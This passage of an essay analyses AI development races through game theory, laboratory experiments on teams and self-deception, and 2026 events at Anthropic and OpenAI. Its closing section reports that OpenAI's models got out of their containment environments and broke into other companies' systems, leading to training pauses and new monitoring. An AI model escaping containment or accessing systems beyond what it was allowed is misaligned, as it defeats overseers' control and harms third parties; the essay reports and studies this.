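The payoffs explain why learning helped. Two players who always cooperate can expect 1,050 points each in a match of average length. A player who always defects against someone who cooperates until betrayed gets 175 in the first round and 75 in each round after that, or 850 in total. A player who cooperates once against a defector loses only 70 points, and will recover them in three rounds if the other side then joins in. Many teams worked this out in their discussions and began to cooperate first, hoping that their opponents would follow.

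In the discussions, more than half of the teams planned at first to defect in every round. The most common reason, which coders found in 42 per cent of cases, was that they did not trust the other team. Only 20 per cent thought just about the immediate gain. The fear seems to have been excessive. If every opponent either always defects or cooperates until betrayed, cooperating earns a team more once over 26 per cent of opponents are of the second kind. In the first match, 36 per cent of teams planned to cooperate first and punish defection. That comparison is not in the paper, and no team could have known the 36 per cent figure in advance. But it suggests that early distrust cost the teams money, as Niebuhr's second prediction implies. The teams also seem to have corrected the mistake faster than individuals did, which the prediction does not imply.

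Cooper and Kagel also tested whether having a partner is enough to change behavior. In one version of the experiment, one partner made all the decisions, and the other received the same payoffs but could not communicate. The deciding partners behaved much like individuals, so the difference between teams and individuals came from discussing the choice and making it together. Niebuhr thought loyalty to other members made people harder on outsiders, but responsibility for a silent partner's earnings had little effect here. This is only weak evidence against his explanation of patriotism, because a stranger in a laboratory inspires much less loyalty than a country does.

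An AI company is in a less favourable position than these teams. After a bad start, the teams could learn from it and try again with someone new, while the leading AI developers have faced mostly the same rivals for years. The first few rounds matter more in a single long match, and teams did worse than individuals in those rounds. Teams were also slower to escape from a bad start. After a round of mutual defection, the outcome changed in the next round 1.7 per cent of the time for teams and 5.0 per cent of the time for individuals. When two teammates disagreed about whether to change course, the one who wanted to carry on as before prevailed 87 per cent of the time. The same caution kept teams cooperating once they had started.

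If players know the game will end soon, the benefits of cooperation may not last. Kagel and McGee (2016), in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, studied matches with a fixed number of rounds. Here too, teams began by cooperating less than individuals and later cooperated more in the early rounds. But they fully expected a defection near the end, which typically came one round earlier with each match. Developers who come to believe that AGI is close may face a similar problem, as Abraham and colleagues' repeated model also implies.

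### An AI race in the laboratory

These experiments did not involve an AI race, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) simulated one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Players could see each other's past choices, earnings, risk and position.

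Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Each player received 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player received 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

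Only a winner or players who tied risked a setback, which came at the end of the race and wiped out everything they had earned in it. Their chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser kept his points however often he had chosen Unsafe.

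Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. But from the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 90 per cent and 55.8 per cent of the time at 60 per cent. The researchers also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe, but it did not.

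Players in the 10 per cent version, which was added later, chose Unsafe more often, 64.0 per cent of the time. This comparison is not fully reliable because 69 per cent of these players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in how often players chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant.

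Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results are better treated as ideas for a new experiment than as confirmed findings. The clearest pattern, which fits a race to the bottom on safety, was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, the estimates imply that the chance of choosing Unsafe rose from 50 to about 70 per cent.

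Even this pattern depends partly on the method. Some pairs may contain two reckless people, who would seem to copy each other even if each ignored the other. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance accounts for each pair's general level of recklessness. In that analysis, the association with the rival's last choice was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

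The effect named in the paper's title is weaker still. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe. Someone who would have chosen Unsafe half the time when level would have chosen it about 57 per cent of the time when a full step behind. The effect was just significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each player's first move, but not when it didn't (p = 0.113).

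### Strategy or anxiety?

Fernández Domingos and Han attribute these choices partly to a fear of falling behind, which sounds like the anxiety that Niebuhr saw as the root of pride. But they inferred this fear from the choices rather than measuring it. A calm player might have made the same choices for strategic reasons.

The rules gave players who were behind a good reason to be reckless. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without any risk and earn 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival chose. If he caught up, he might also win the prize. Weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take few precautions for a similar reason. A player who was ahead had more to lose from another Unsafe choice, because he was the one likely to face the risk.

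Staying behind could even be the best plan. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and one player always chooses Unsafe. If the second player does the same, he will tie but average only 6.8 points, because a setback will probably wipe out his earnings. If he instead chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe from then on, he will finish half a step behind, face no risk and average 16.6 points.

However, the players did not respond to the risk as good strategists would have. The table shows player A's average points when both players make the same choice in every round. The figures follow from the paper's formulas.

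| Average points for A | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| A always Unsafe, B always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| A always Safe, B always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At 10 per cent, A does better with Unsafe whatever B does, and both players prefer a reckless race to a careful one. At 60 and 90 per cent, the game is a Stag Hunt. At 60 per cent, A should choose Safe only if it is at least 68 per cent sure that B will, but at 90 per cent it needs to be only about 3 per cent sure. If the players had been weighing these payoffs, they should have been much more careful at 90 per cent, yet they chose Unsafe equally often.

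Real players could change their choices during the race, so some Unsafe play was sensible even at 90 per cent. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move would win a nine-round race with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. But someone who chose Unsafe in 56 per cent of rounds, as these players did on average, would face a risk of about 50 per cent if he won. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. When payoffs strongly influenced what players copied, Unsafe play almost disappeared at 90 per cent. The model matched the real players best when that influence was weak and random variation was high.

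The players therefore seem to have paid more attention to each other than to the size of the risk. A strict incentive model doesn't easily explain this, but it isn't evidence of anxiety either. They may have been copying, retaliating, or following a rule of thumb about not falling too far behind. A better test would use a situation in which fear and strategy would lead to different choices, such as that of the player who stays half a step behind at 90 per cent. If his rival slows down near the end, he can draw level by choosing Unsafe again, but he would then share the risk and expect to earn less. Catching up anyway would suggest that he hated being behind, since a strategist would stay where he was.

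### Whether leaders relax

Niebuhr's fifth prediction was that a group that pulls ahead will still feel insecure and keep pushing. Fernández Domingos and Han report that leaders chose Unsafe less often, which seems to count against him, but this held only after both players had chosen Safe. The evidence that followers are reckless comes from the same narrow result.

After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared, and the estimates slightly associate larger leads with more Unsafe play. When the analysis gave race position a single effect across all these situations, leaders were no more careful than followers. Someone who accepts Niebuhr's account might say that people who got ahead by taking risks were unable to stop. It is at least as likely that some people chose Unsafe throughout and were ahead for that reason. Because Unsafe play produces leads, it is difficult to tell from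 these data how being ahead affects players' choices.

The leaders also never had the kind of security Niebuhr wrote about. A leader who was a full step ahead and switched to Safe would lose the lead after two Unsafe moves by the rival, and nobody knew which round would be the last. Continuing to choose Unsafe in that position is reasonable and need not show pride. A proper test of prediction 5 would give one side a lead that its rival could not overcome, then see whether that side kept making sacrifices to extend it.

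The stakes were also small. The session took about 20 minutes, and a setback cost the winner a few pounds but didn't harm the rival or anyone outside the race. The experiment therefore can't show how much weight players would give to other people's safety, which is what prediction 1 is about.

The experiment tested individuals, which is its most important limit for a comparison with Niebuhr. He thought individuals could sometimes restrain themselves in ways that groups could not, so the behaviour of individual players, whether calm leaders or reckless followers, would neither refute nor confirm his view of groups. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiment, but it does not fill this gap because it replaced the people with seven AI language models, which showed no common strategy. A model could recall the rules well but still track the race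 poorly and mistake the payoffs, so the models' choices are weak evidence of strategy.

The obvious next experiment is to run the same race between teams. Cooper and Kagel's results suggest that teams would start with more distrust than individuals, and so choose Unsafe more often. An aggressive start could last, since individuals who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it more often later, and teams are slow to abandon an established pattern. But if teams also reason better than individuals, they should notice that a maximum risk of 90 per cent calls for much more care than one of 60 per cent. Teams that became more careful as the risk rose would behave as an incentive model predicts. The results would fit Niebuhr's account better if teams clearly recognised the higher risk in their discussions but still raced as hard as before, each explaining that the other side could not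 be trusted.

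## Self-deception about risk and about one's own virtue

Niebuhr's fourth prediction was that groups believe their own justifications. In most of the race models described so far, a player's estimate of the danger is either correct or fixed in advance. But if a group's wishes bias its estimate, it may act as if it were in a different game.

### How a lower estimate changes the game

Suppose again that, in the game from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, winning is worth 10 (*W*) and disaster means a loss of 90 (*D*). A company whose rival pauses then does better by building only if the probability of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), or 10 per cent. Suppose the real risk is 20 per cent. Two companies that accept this figure are in a Stag Hunt, and each will pause if it is confident enough that the other will.

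Now suppose the staff of one company talk each other into believing the risk is only 5 per cent. They look hard for mistakes in the alarming studies and accept the reassuring ones with little scrutiny. The company now thinks it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It expects to gain 5 on average by building while its rival pauses, so it builds, but its actual average result is a loss of 10.

Its leaders wouldn't feel reckless. At 5 per cent, they expect to lose 4.5 in a race, so they can sincerely say they would prefer a joint pause. They also think they have no choice, because building looks better whatever the rival does. If both companies race, each actually loses 18.

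A company that lied about the risk would behave differently from one that deceived itself. If its leaders privately believed the risk was 20 per cent but told the public it was 5, they would still pause once they were sure their rival had paused. Leaders who believed the lower figure would take the lead instead.

One self-deceived company is enough to start the race. A realistic rival that sees it building will lose 18 by joining in and 26 by holding back, so the rival joins in. The first company can then point to the rival's conduct as proof that it was right to distrust the rival.

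A company can talk itself into building even if its estimate of the risk stays above 10 per cent. If it thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to pause, it will pause at a risk of 20 per cent but build if it talks its estimate down to 15. It could also accept the 20 per cent and play down the harm. If it came to see disaster as only three times as bad as winning is good, it would build at any risk below 25 per cent.

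*Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, argues that the race remains a Prisoner's Dilemma only while both sides believe they can race and win, and that evidence and persuasion could change that belief. This is plausible for companies that are honestly mistaken, but a company that discounts unwelcome evidence would be harder to persuade.

### Why believing one's own story might pay

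In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), the psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. They argue that a person who believes a falsehood does not show the signs that give liars away, does not have to keep two stories straight, and may face less punishment if others find out. People who think too well of themselves can also show more confidence than they have earned, which brings social advantages. They suggest that one mind can be both deceiver and deceived because its conscious memories and attitudes can differ from its unconscious ones.

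Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this idea on 288 people who had taken an intelligence test. Half were told that they could earn €15 by persuading "employers", in short face-to-face interviews, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two of a group of four, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. Unbiased estimates would average 50 per cent. Those who knew they would try to persuade someone averaged 62.0 per cent, and the others averaged 57.8 per cent.

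This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it lost significance when the researchers left out one very pessimistic person in the control group. A follow-up with 400 people gave stronger results, with averages of 60.8 and 54.4 per cent (p = 0.006).

Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence helped candidates impress employers. They gave the candidates feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some became more confident by luck. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the employers' estimate of a candidate by about 0.32 points. The advantage did not appear when employers had first taken a short lesson in spotting lies. The researchers had expected the lesson to make sincere confidence more valuable, so this result fits the theory poorly.

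Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same two effects in another experiment. They also found that people who could gather information about their own performance searched in ways likely to bring good news.

The leaders of an AI company have to persuade investors, recruits and governments that they can handle a dangerous technology. If these results carry over, leaders who believe this themselves will be more persuasive, and the need to persuade will strengthen their belief. But the experiments tested individuals, so they support the idea behind prediction 4 without showing that groups are especially prone to self-deception. The effect was also small. A shift of 4 to 6 points would lower a company's risk estimate from 12 per cent to below the 10 per cent threshold, but not from 20 per cent to 5.

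### How denial spreads through an organisation

The Princeton economist Roland Bénabou offers a different reason for self-deception, which is that hope feels better than dread. His *Groupthink* (2013) models people who work on a joint project and all see the same news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each person either accepts it or puts it out of mind, perhaps unconsciously. Each then decides whether to keep working. Until the results arrive, they feel hope or dread depending on what they expect.

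In an invented example that follows Bénabou's equations, the news is good 80 per cent of the time. If everyone works, the project eventually brings each person 10 after good news and −10 after bad news. A fifth of an employee's result depends on her own work and the rest on her colleagues'. Working itself counts as −1 for her, and her feelings about the future count a quarter as much as the future itself. The table shows her overall result after bad news.

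| Employee's result after bad news | Colleagues accept it | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | 0 | −10 |
| She denies it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

If everyone accepts the news, everyone stops and nobody loses anything. If she alone denies it, she loses 1 by working and another 2 from the results of her work. That total of 3 is more than the 2.5 she gains from hoping for 10, so she accepts the news.

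If her colleagues deny the bad news, she loses 8 from their work whatever she does. If she accepts the news, she loses another 2 from dreading that loss, for a total of 10. If she joins them in denial, she loses a total of 11 in effort and results, but she now expects the project to bring her 6 on average, and that hope is worth 1.5. She expects 6 rather than 10 because she knows she tends to forget bad news, so she is only 80 per cent sure the news was good. Her net loss from denial is 9.5, so denial is now slightly better for her than accepting the truth.

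The employees are in a kind of Stag Hunt over what to believe, and they are all much better off when everyone faces the facts. The same employee would also be realistic if the whole result depended on her own work, because denial would then lower her payoff by 8.5.

Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Here *q* is the probability of good news, *H* and *L* are the project's value after good and bad news, and *α* is the share of a person's result that depends on their own work. Realism and denial can both be equilibria if (1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) is less than (1 − *α*)(−*L*). In the example, the first quantity is 4 and the second is 8. People must also give their feelings the right weight, which in the example is between about 0.21 and 0.30. Below that range everyone is realistic, and above it everyone is in denial.

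Denial limits itself when a project is still worth doing after bad news (*L* > 0). Bénabou's example is a bank that makes ordinary mortgage loans, which usually stay profitable in a mild recession. If an employee's colleagues are too optimistic and keep working hard, their effort makes the bad news less bad for her, so she has less reason to avoid it.

Worse news can end a group's denial by making each employee's own mistakes more damaging. But it also makes her colleagues' mistakes more frightening, and when their fates are closely tied, a group that had been realistic may fall into denial.

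In a hierarchy, denial and realism both spread mostly from the top down. A manager's bad decision can cost workers their jobs, while a worker's wasted effort hardly hurts the manager, so workers have more reason to deny the manager's mistakes to themselves than the manager has to deny theirs. Niebuhr describes rulers who discourage criticism, but in Bénabou's model workers adopt their leader's view without any pressure from above.

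When someone brings up the bad news again, the other members may not want to hear it. But before any news arrives, all the members would be better off with a rule that protected such people. In the example, denial leaves each member worse off by 9.5 after bad news. It also leaves them worse off by 1 after good news, because people who know that they forget bad news can't fully enjoy good news. The average loss is 2.7. So a company could have good reason to promise to protect its critics, and later be tempted to break that promise.

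Bénabou expects denial to be most common where a new and complex technology is usually profitable but could be disastrous, and where people can't easily leave. Leading AI companies seem to fit the first half of this description. Their staff can change jobs, but nobody could escape an AI disaster. Denial might also spread from one company to another, though Bénabou does not discuss this, because a rival's recklessness makes the truth harder to face. A company that accepts that the risk is 20 per cent can expect to be safe if its rival pauses, but must expect to lose at least 18 if its rival builds.

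An earlier version of Bénabou's paper also applied the model to fatalism and collective resignation. The belief that AI will arrive whatever anyone does might work this way. People who hold it avoid the effort of trying to slow AI down. If enough people hold it, their inaction leaves anyone who would try with less hope of succeeding, which helps make the belief true.

The best evidence that insiders believe their own optimism comes from the American housing bubble. Bénabou describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell when prices fell. People who knew the market was about to crash would hardly have done this with their own money. Other researchers found that banks' analysts understood well what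 a fall in house prices would do to these securities, but thought a fall very unlikely. Researchers at an AI company could make the same kind of mistake by describing a disaster accurately but giving it too low a probability.

Bénabou's model shows that rational-choice theory can include self-deception. His employees weigh the comfort of denial against the harm it does, and allow for their own unreliable memory. The model also gives some support to Niebuhr's second prediction, that groups reason less well than their members, since people who would be realistic alone can be in denial together. The experiments on groups in the previous section found little sign of this, but in most of them bad news would not have meant a large shared loss for the members.

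Bénabou and Niebuhr differ about how permanent self-deception is. In Bénabou's model, it can disappear when mistakes do more harm to the person who makes them or when members' fates are less closely tied, and one group may deceive itself while another with identical payoffs does not. Niebuhr traced self-deception to an anxiety that no change of payoffs would remove. The weight people give to hope and dread plays a partly similar role in Bénabou's model, but Bénabou takes that weight as given, while Niebuhr tried to explain the anxiety.

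The evidence is also mixed on whether hope motivates self-deception. In their follow-up experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele found no sign that people had inflated their confidence to enjoy pleasant expectations. But Bénabou cites an experiment by Mayraz, who assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price. Their forecasts of the price varied with what they stood to gain, even though they were paid for accuracy. Schwardmann and van der Weele may have found no effect because a score on a laboratory test matters too little for people to savour or dread it.

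### Thinking oneself the safer developer

Leaders who race while publicly warning that the risk is high might be deceiving themselves about how they compare with their rivals, since self-deception about the size of the risk does not easily explain their behaviour. Tan's saviour premium depends only on the comparison with rivals, so a company can think its own AI dangerous and still hurry to go first.

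Tan calculates how valuable the prize must be before a company would rather go first than let its rival do so. If going first costs *I* and the company thinks each side has the same probability *π* of releasing a safe AI, the prize must be worth at least *I*/*π*, or about 56 when *I* is 50 and *π* is 0.9. If the company still puts its own probability at 0.9 but its rival's at only 0.8, the minimum falls to (*I* − 0.1*D*)/0.9, where *D* is the cost of disaster. With *I* still at 50, that is about 22 when *D* is 300. It is below zero when *D* is 600, so the company would go first even if the prize were worthless.

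Greater fear of disaster therefore makes small errors about oneself more dangerous. Suppose two equally careful companies each have a 0.85 probability of releasing a safe AI, but each believes its own probability is 0.89. This error is about as large as the effect in Schwardmann and van der Weele's first experiment. When *D* is 600, it halves the smallest prize for which each company would go first, from about 59 to 29.

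A company's belief that it is safer than its rival resembles what Niebuhr called pride of virtue, but Tan does not say that the belief comes from pride or must be false. He suggests that a fuller model could let companies invest different amounts in safety, in which case one would actually be safer. An outsider who knows only that both companies claim to be safer cannot tell which one is wrong.

The formula could be used to tell a well-founded belief from pride, though Tan does not propose this. The premium becomes negative if the rival is safer. If a company learned that its own probability was 0.8 and its rival's was 0.9, it would have a reason worth 0.1*D* to let the rival go first, as strong as its earlier reason to hurry. If safety is really its motive, evidence that a rival is more careful should make it slow down, or even help the rival, but Niebuhr would expect it to find fault with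 the evidence instead.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

A race can also start when nobody is deceiving themselves. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who can each take a step that would affect everyone. All of them want only the common good, and each acts on an independent judgement of whether the step would do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues show that someone will take the step more often than is best, which they call the unilateralist's curse.

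It takes only one developer who judges the risk acceptable for the AI to be built, so the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will underestimate the risk and build it. Suppose the real risk from building AI is 20 per cent, building is worthwhile only below 10 per cent, and each developer has an independent one-in-six chance of making an honest mistake large enough to put its estimate below 10. The chance that someone builds is 17 per cent with one developer, 60 per cent with five and 84 per cent with ten. With several developers, the AI would probably get built even if their estimates were right on average.

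*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value. The AI race adds a further problem, because although the other developers can refuse to start, joining in may be their best reply once the most optimistic one has started, even if their own estimates are accurate.

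Tan describes his saviour result as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the two work differently. The curse comes from mistakes that differ between developers, so it gets worse as the number of developers grows, and no developer has to think itself better than the others. The saviour premium can make two developers race even if they agree exactly about how dangerous a careless developer would be, as long as each thinks the other is the careless one.

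Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", by which people would defer more to the group's judgement. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, argues that acting without general consent has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This objection is serious for most inventions, but weaker for AI that might cause human extinction, because no historical record could include a mistake of that kind.

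A developer can also correct for the curse by considering the others' estimates. Suppose five developers seem equally well informed and their estimates are 5, 18, 20, 25 and 32 per cent. The average is 20, so the developer with the lowest estimate should suspect a mistake. If it learns the other four figures and still acts on 5 per cent, the curse no longer fully explains its decision. It may have better information than the others or be biased.

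The unilateralist's curse explains how a race begins better than it explains how the race continues. AI developers now know that many well-informed people disagree with them. Many developers also say that the danger is considerable, so they are not optimists in the simplest sense. But the race could still select for other beliefs, because the people most likely to start AI companies are those who think they would be safer than their rivals or that the prize is enormous.

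### Telling the explanations apart

If an AI company's staff thought the risk was lower than outsiders did, they might have deceived themselves, as Niebuhr's account requires. But optimists might also have been more willing to join the company, or the staff might know more than outsiders.

People's personal investments cannot show whether working at a company changed their beliefs. The mortgage managers who bought houses at the peak were evidently sincere, but they may have gone into the business because they were already optimistic about housing. Bénabou mentions a model by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already agree with them. A company could become very optimistic this way without anyone's beliefs changing. The same would happen if worried employees left.

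Asking the same people before and after they joined would help distinguish selection from self-deception. Suppose a company's staff put the risk at 8 per cent on average and outside specialists put it at 20. If the staff's average was 8 per cent before they applied, selection explains the gap. If it was 20 per cent then and fell to 8 after they joined, selection does not explain the gap, but they might have deceived themselves or learned something reassuring.

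Changes in what employees stand to gain could show whether self-deception or knowledge better explains their estimates of the risk. If a company's share price rose for reasons unrelated to safety, employees with many shares would gain much more than colleagues with the same information but few shares. If the employees with many shares then lowered their estimates by more, self-deception would be the better explanation. Mayraz's experiment is a cleaner test because he randomly chose who would gain from a high price.

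Researchers could also compare how people respond to good and bad news. In experiments by Eil and Rao that Bénabou describes, people adjusted their beliefs about as much as they should after good news about their intelligence or looks, but too little after bad news. Investment managers similarly trade more boldly after a good year but do not become noticeably more cautious after a bad one. An AI researcher who disagreed honestly with outsiders should respond as readily to a frightening test result as to a reassuring one of the same quality.

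Tests like these could show whether beliefs follow interest, which Niebuhr and Bénabou both expect.

Recent polls show that the American public is worried about AI, but they are a poor basis for comparing developers with outsiders. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026, in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday. An AI agent found these figures for the post.

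The estimates of 10 per cent or more that the post attributes to Amodei and Musk don't show that they are less worried than the public. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent might call it "somewhat likely" or "not very likely", and the Pew question was about speed rather than disaster. Both chief executives often speak about the danger, so they may also not be typical of their employees. Researchers could make a useful comparison by asking developers' staff, outside specialists and the public for the probability of the same event by the same date.

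A study of this self-deception would also have to ask each developer's staff how much safer they think AI would be in their own company's hands than in a rival's. If every company's staff ranked their own company safest, most of them would have to be wrong, and an outsider could tell this without knowing the true risk.

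## When AI developers held back and when they did not

Until researchers carry out such surveys, the best evidence about developers' motives is what they did in 2026, by which time they had much to lose by holding back. Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop and later delayed a model, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice. One can compare each decision with what Niebuhr's account and the game-theoretic models would have predicted. Neither the companies nor their critics discussed Niebuhr, so any application of his theory to these events is an inference.

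### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's leaders had for years presented this promise as evidence that they would withstand market pressure, according to *TIME* magazine (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*). On 24 February 2026, the company introduced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the pledge and, Semafor reported, replaced it with more flexible responses.

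Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. *PC Gamer* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

A game theorist could have predicted both the promise and its withdrawal. While the dangerous level is far away, a company gives up little by promising to stop there, and the promise may attract recruits and customers. Once the level is near, the company has to be ready to pause even while its rivals build, and pausing then is always a mistake in the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

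Niebuhr would also have expected the company to withdraw the promise and to give a moral reason. Kaplan's reason was moral in the sense that it concerned the effect on everyone, not only on Anthropic. It may still be true. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a company that paused and lost would have helped nobody. But in Gan's model, one laboratory that slowed down alone would still make a catastrophe noticeably less likely. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic had promised to stop, not just to slow down. If Gan's model is nearer the truth, Kaplan could accurately have said that stopping would hurt Anthropic too much, but not that it would help nobody. A follower of Niebuhr would expect a company to prefer saying that stopping would help nobody, and to believe it.

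Anthropic continued to hold models back. In October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay began in the same month that the pledge ended, which suggests that Anthropic didn't drop the pledge simply to go faster. But the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it seems, because Mythos could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software, so an early release might have brought Anthropic lawsuits and blame. A company can also keep using a model that it doesn't yet sell.

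In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Tech Trenches describes its new position as a promise to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A company in a Stag Hunt would have good reason to replace an unconditional promise with a conditional one. But a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma could make the same offer if it expected a rival to refuse, since it would then not have to slow down. Observers could tell the two companies apart only if all the rivals accepted.

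### A letter that the leaders could sign

On 28 July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control it (6abc, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei, several of his co-founders, Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

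The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a Stag Hunt equally well. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each company would also prefer to race even if it knew all the others had slowed, and the signatories did not say that.

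Niebuhr thought groups left self-criticism to a prophetic minority and tended to treat it as disloyalty. The more than a thousand employees who signed a public letter warning about their own industry fit that description less well than they first seem to, because some of them ran the companies concerned. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the letter but put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The staff asked a government to prepare tools in case everyone needed them, but did not ask their employers to stop anything.

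This limits what the letter can show about whether members are less selfish than their group. Suppose an employee expects her shares to lose $200,000 in value if only her company slows down, but $50,000 if the whole industry does. If she supports only an industry-wide slowdown, the extra safety could be worth anywhere between $50,000 and $200,000 to her. Her employer could support only an industry-wide slowdown for the same reason. A petition asking one company to slow down whatever its rivals did would have been a better test, because signing it would have meant opposing the group's interest as well as the industry's.

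Some of the dissent appears to have been more uncomfortable. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list from the day of publication, shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, so about 24 per cent hid their names. In the laboratory, anonymity made groups more competitive because members could escape blame for a selfish choice. Here it may have let people criticise their group without being blamed for disloyalty. They may also have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, or have worked at companies whose leaders had not signed. A breakdown of the anonymous signatures by company would help to distinguish between these explanations.

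Two of the named signatories explained the race much as a game theorist would. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people "must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. His colleague Alex Zhao compared it to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. As Axios reports them, neither remark is about OpenAI's own wish to win. A follower of Niebuhr would notice that omission, but these are the comments of only two people out of the 70 who commented publicly, so they are little evidence of what the rest thought.

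The letter is also relevant to the prediction that members' devotion makes a group more selfish. Many founders and chief scientists who have given their companies years of work signed it. Their signing would count against the prediction if they had then held their companies back. But signing did not require Pachocki, for example, to turn OpenAI's research away from AI that improves AI.

People give up more by resigning than by signing a statement. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks concern about safety became mainstream after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted about it. A resignation may influence the public, but it also removes a critic from the group, so those who remain may agree more easily.

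### OpenAI's two pauses

In July and September, AI models at OpenAI got out of the environments meant to contain them, and in July they broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that uses feedback to improve how a model behaves) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

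The September pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems, and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

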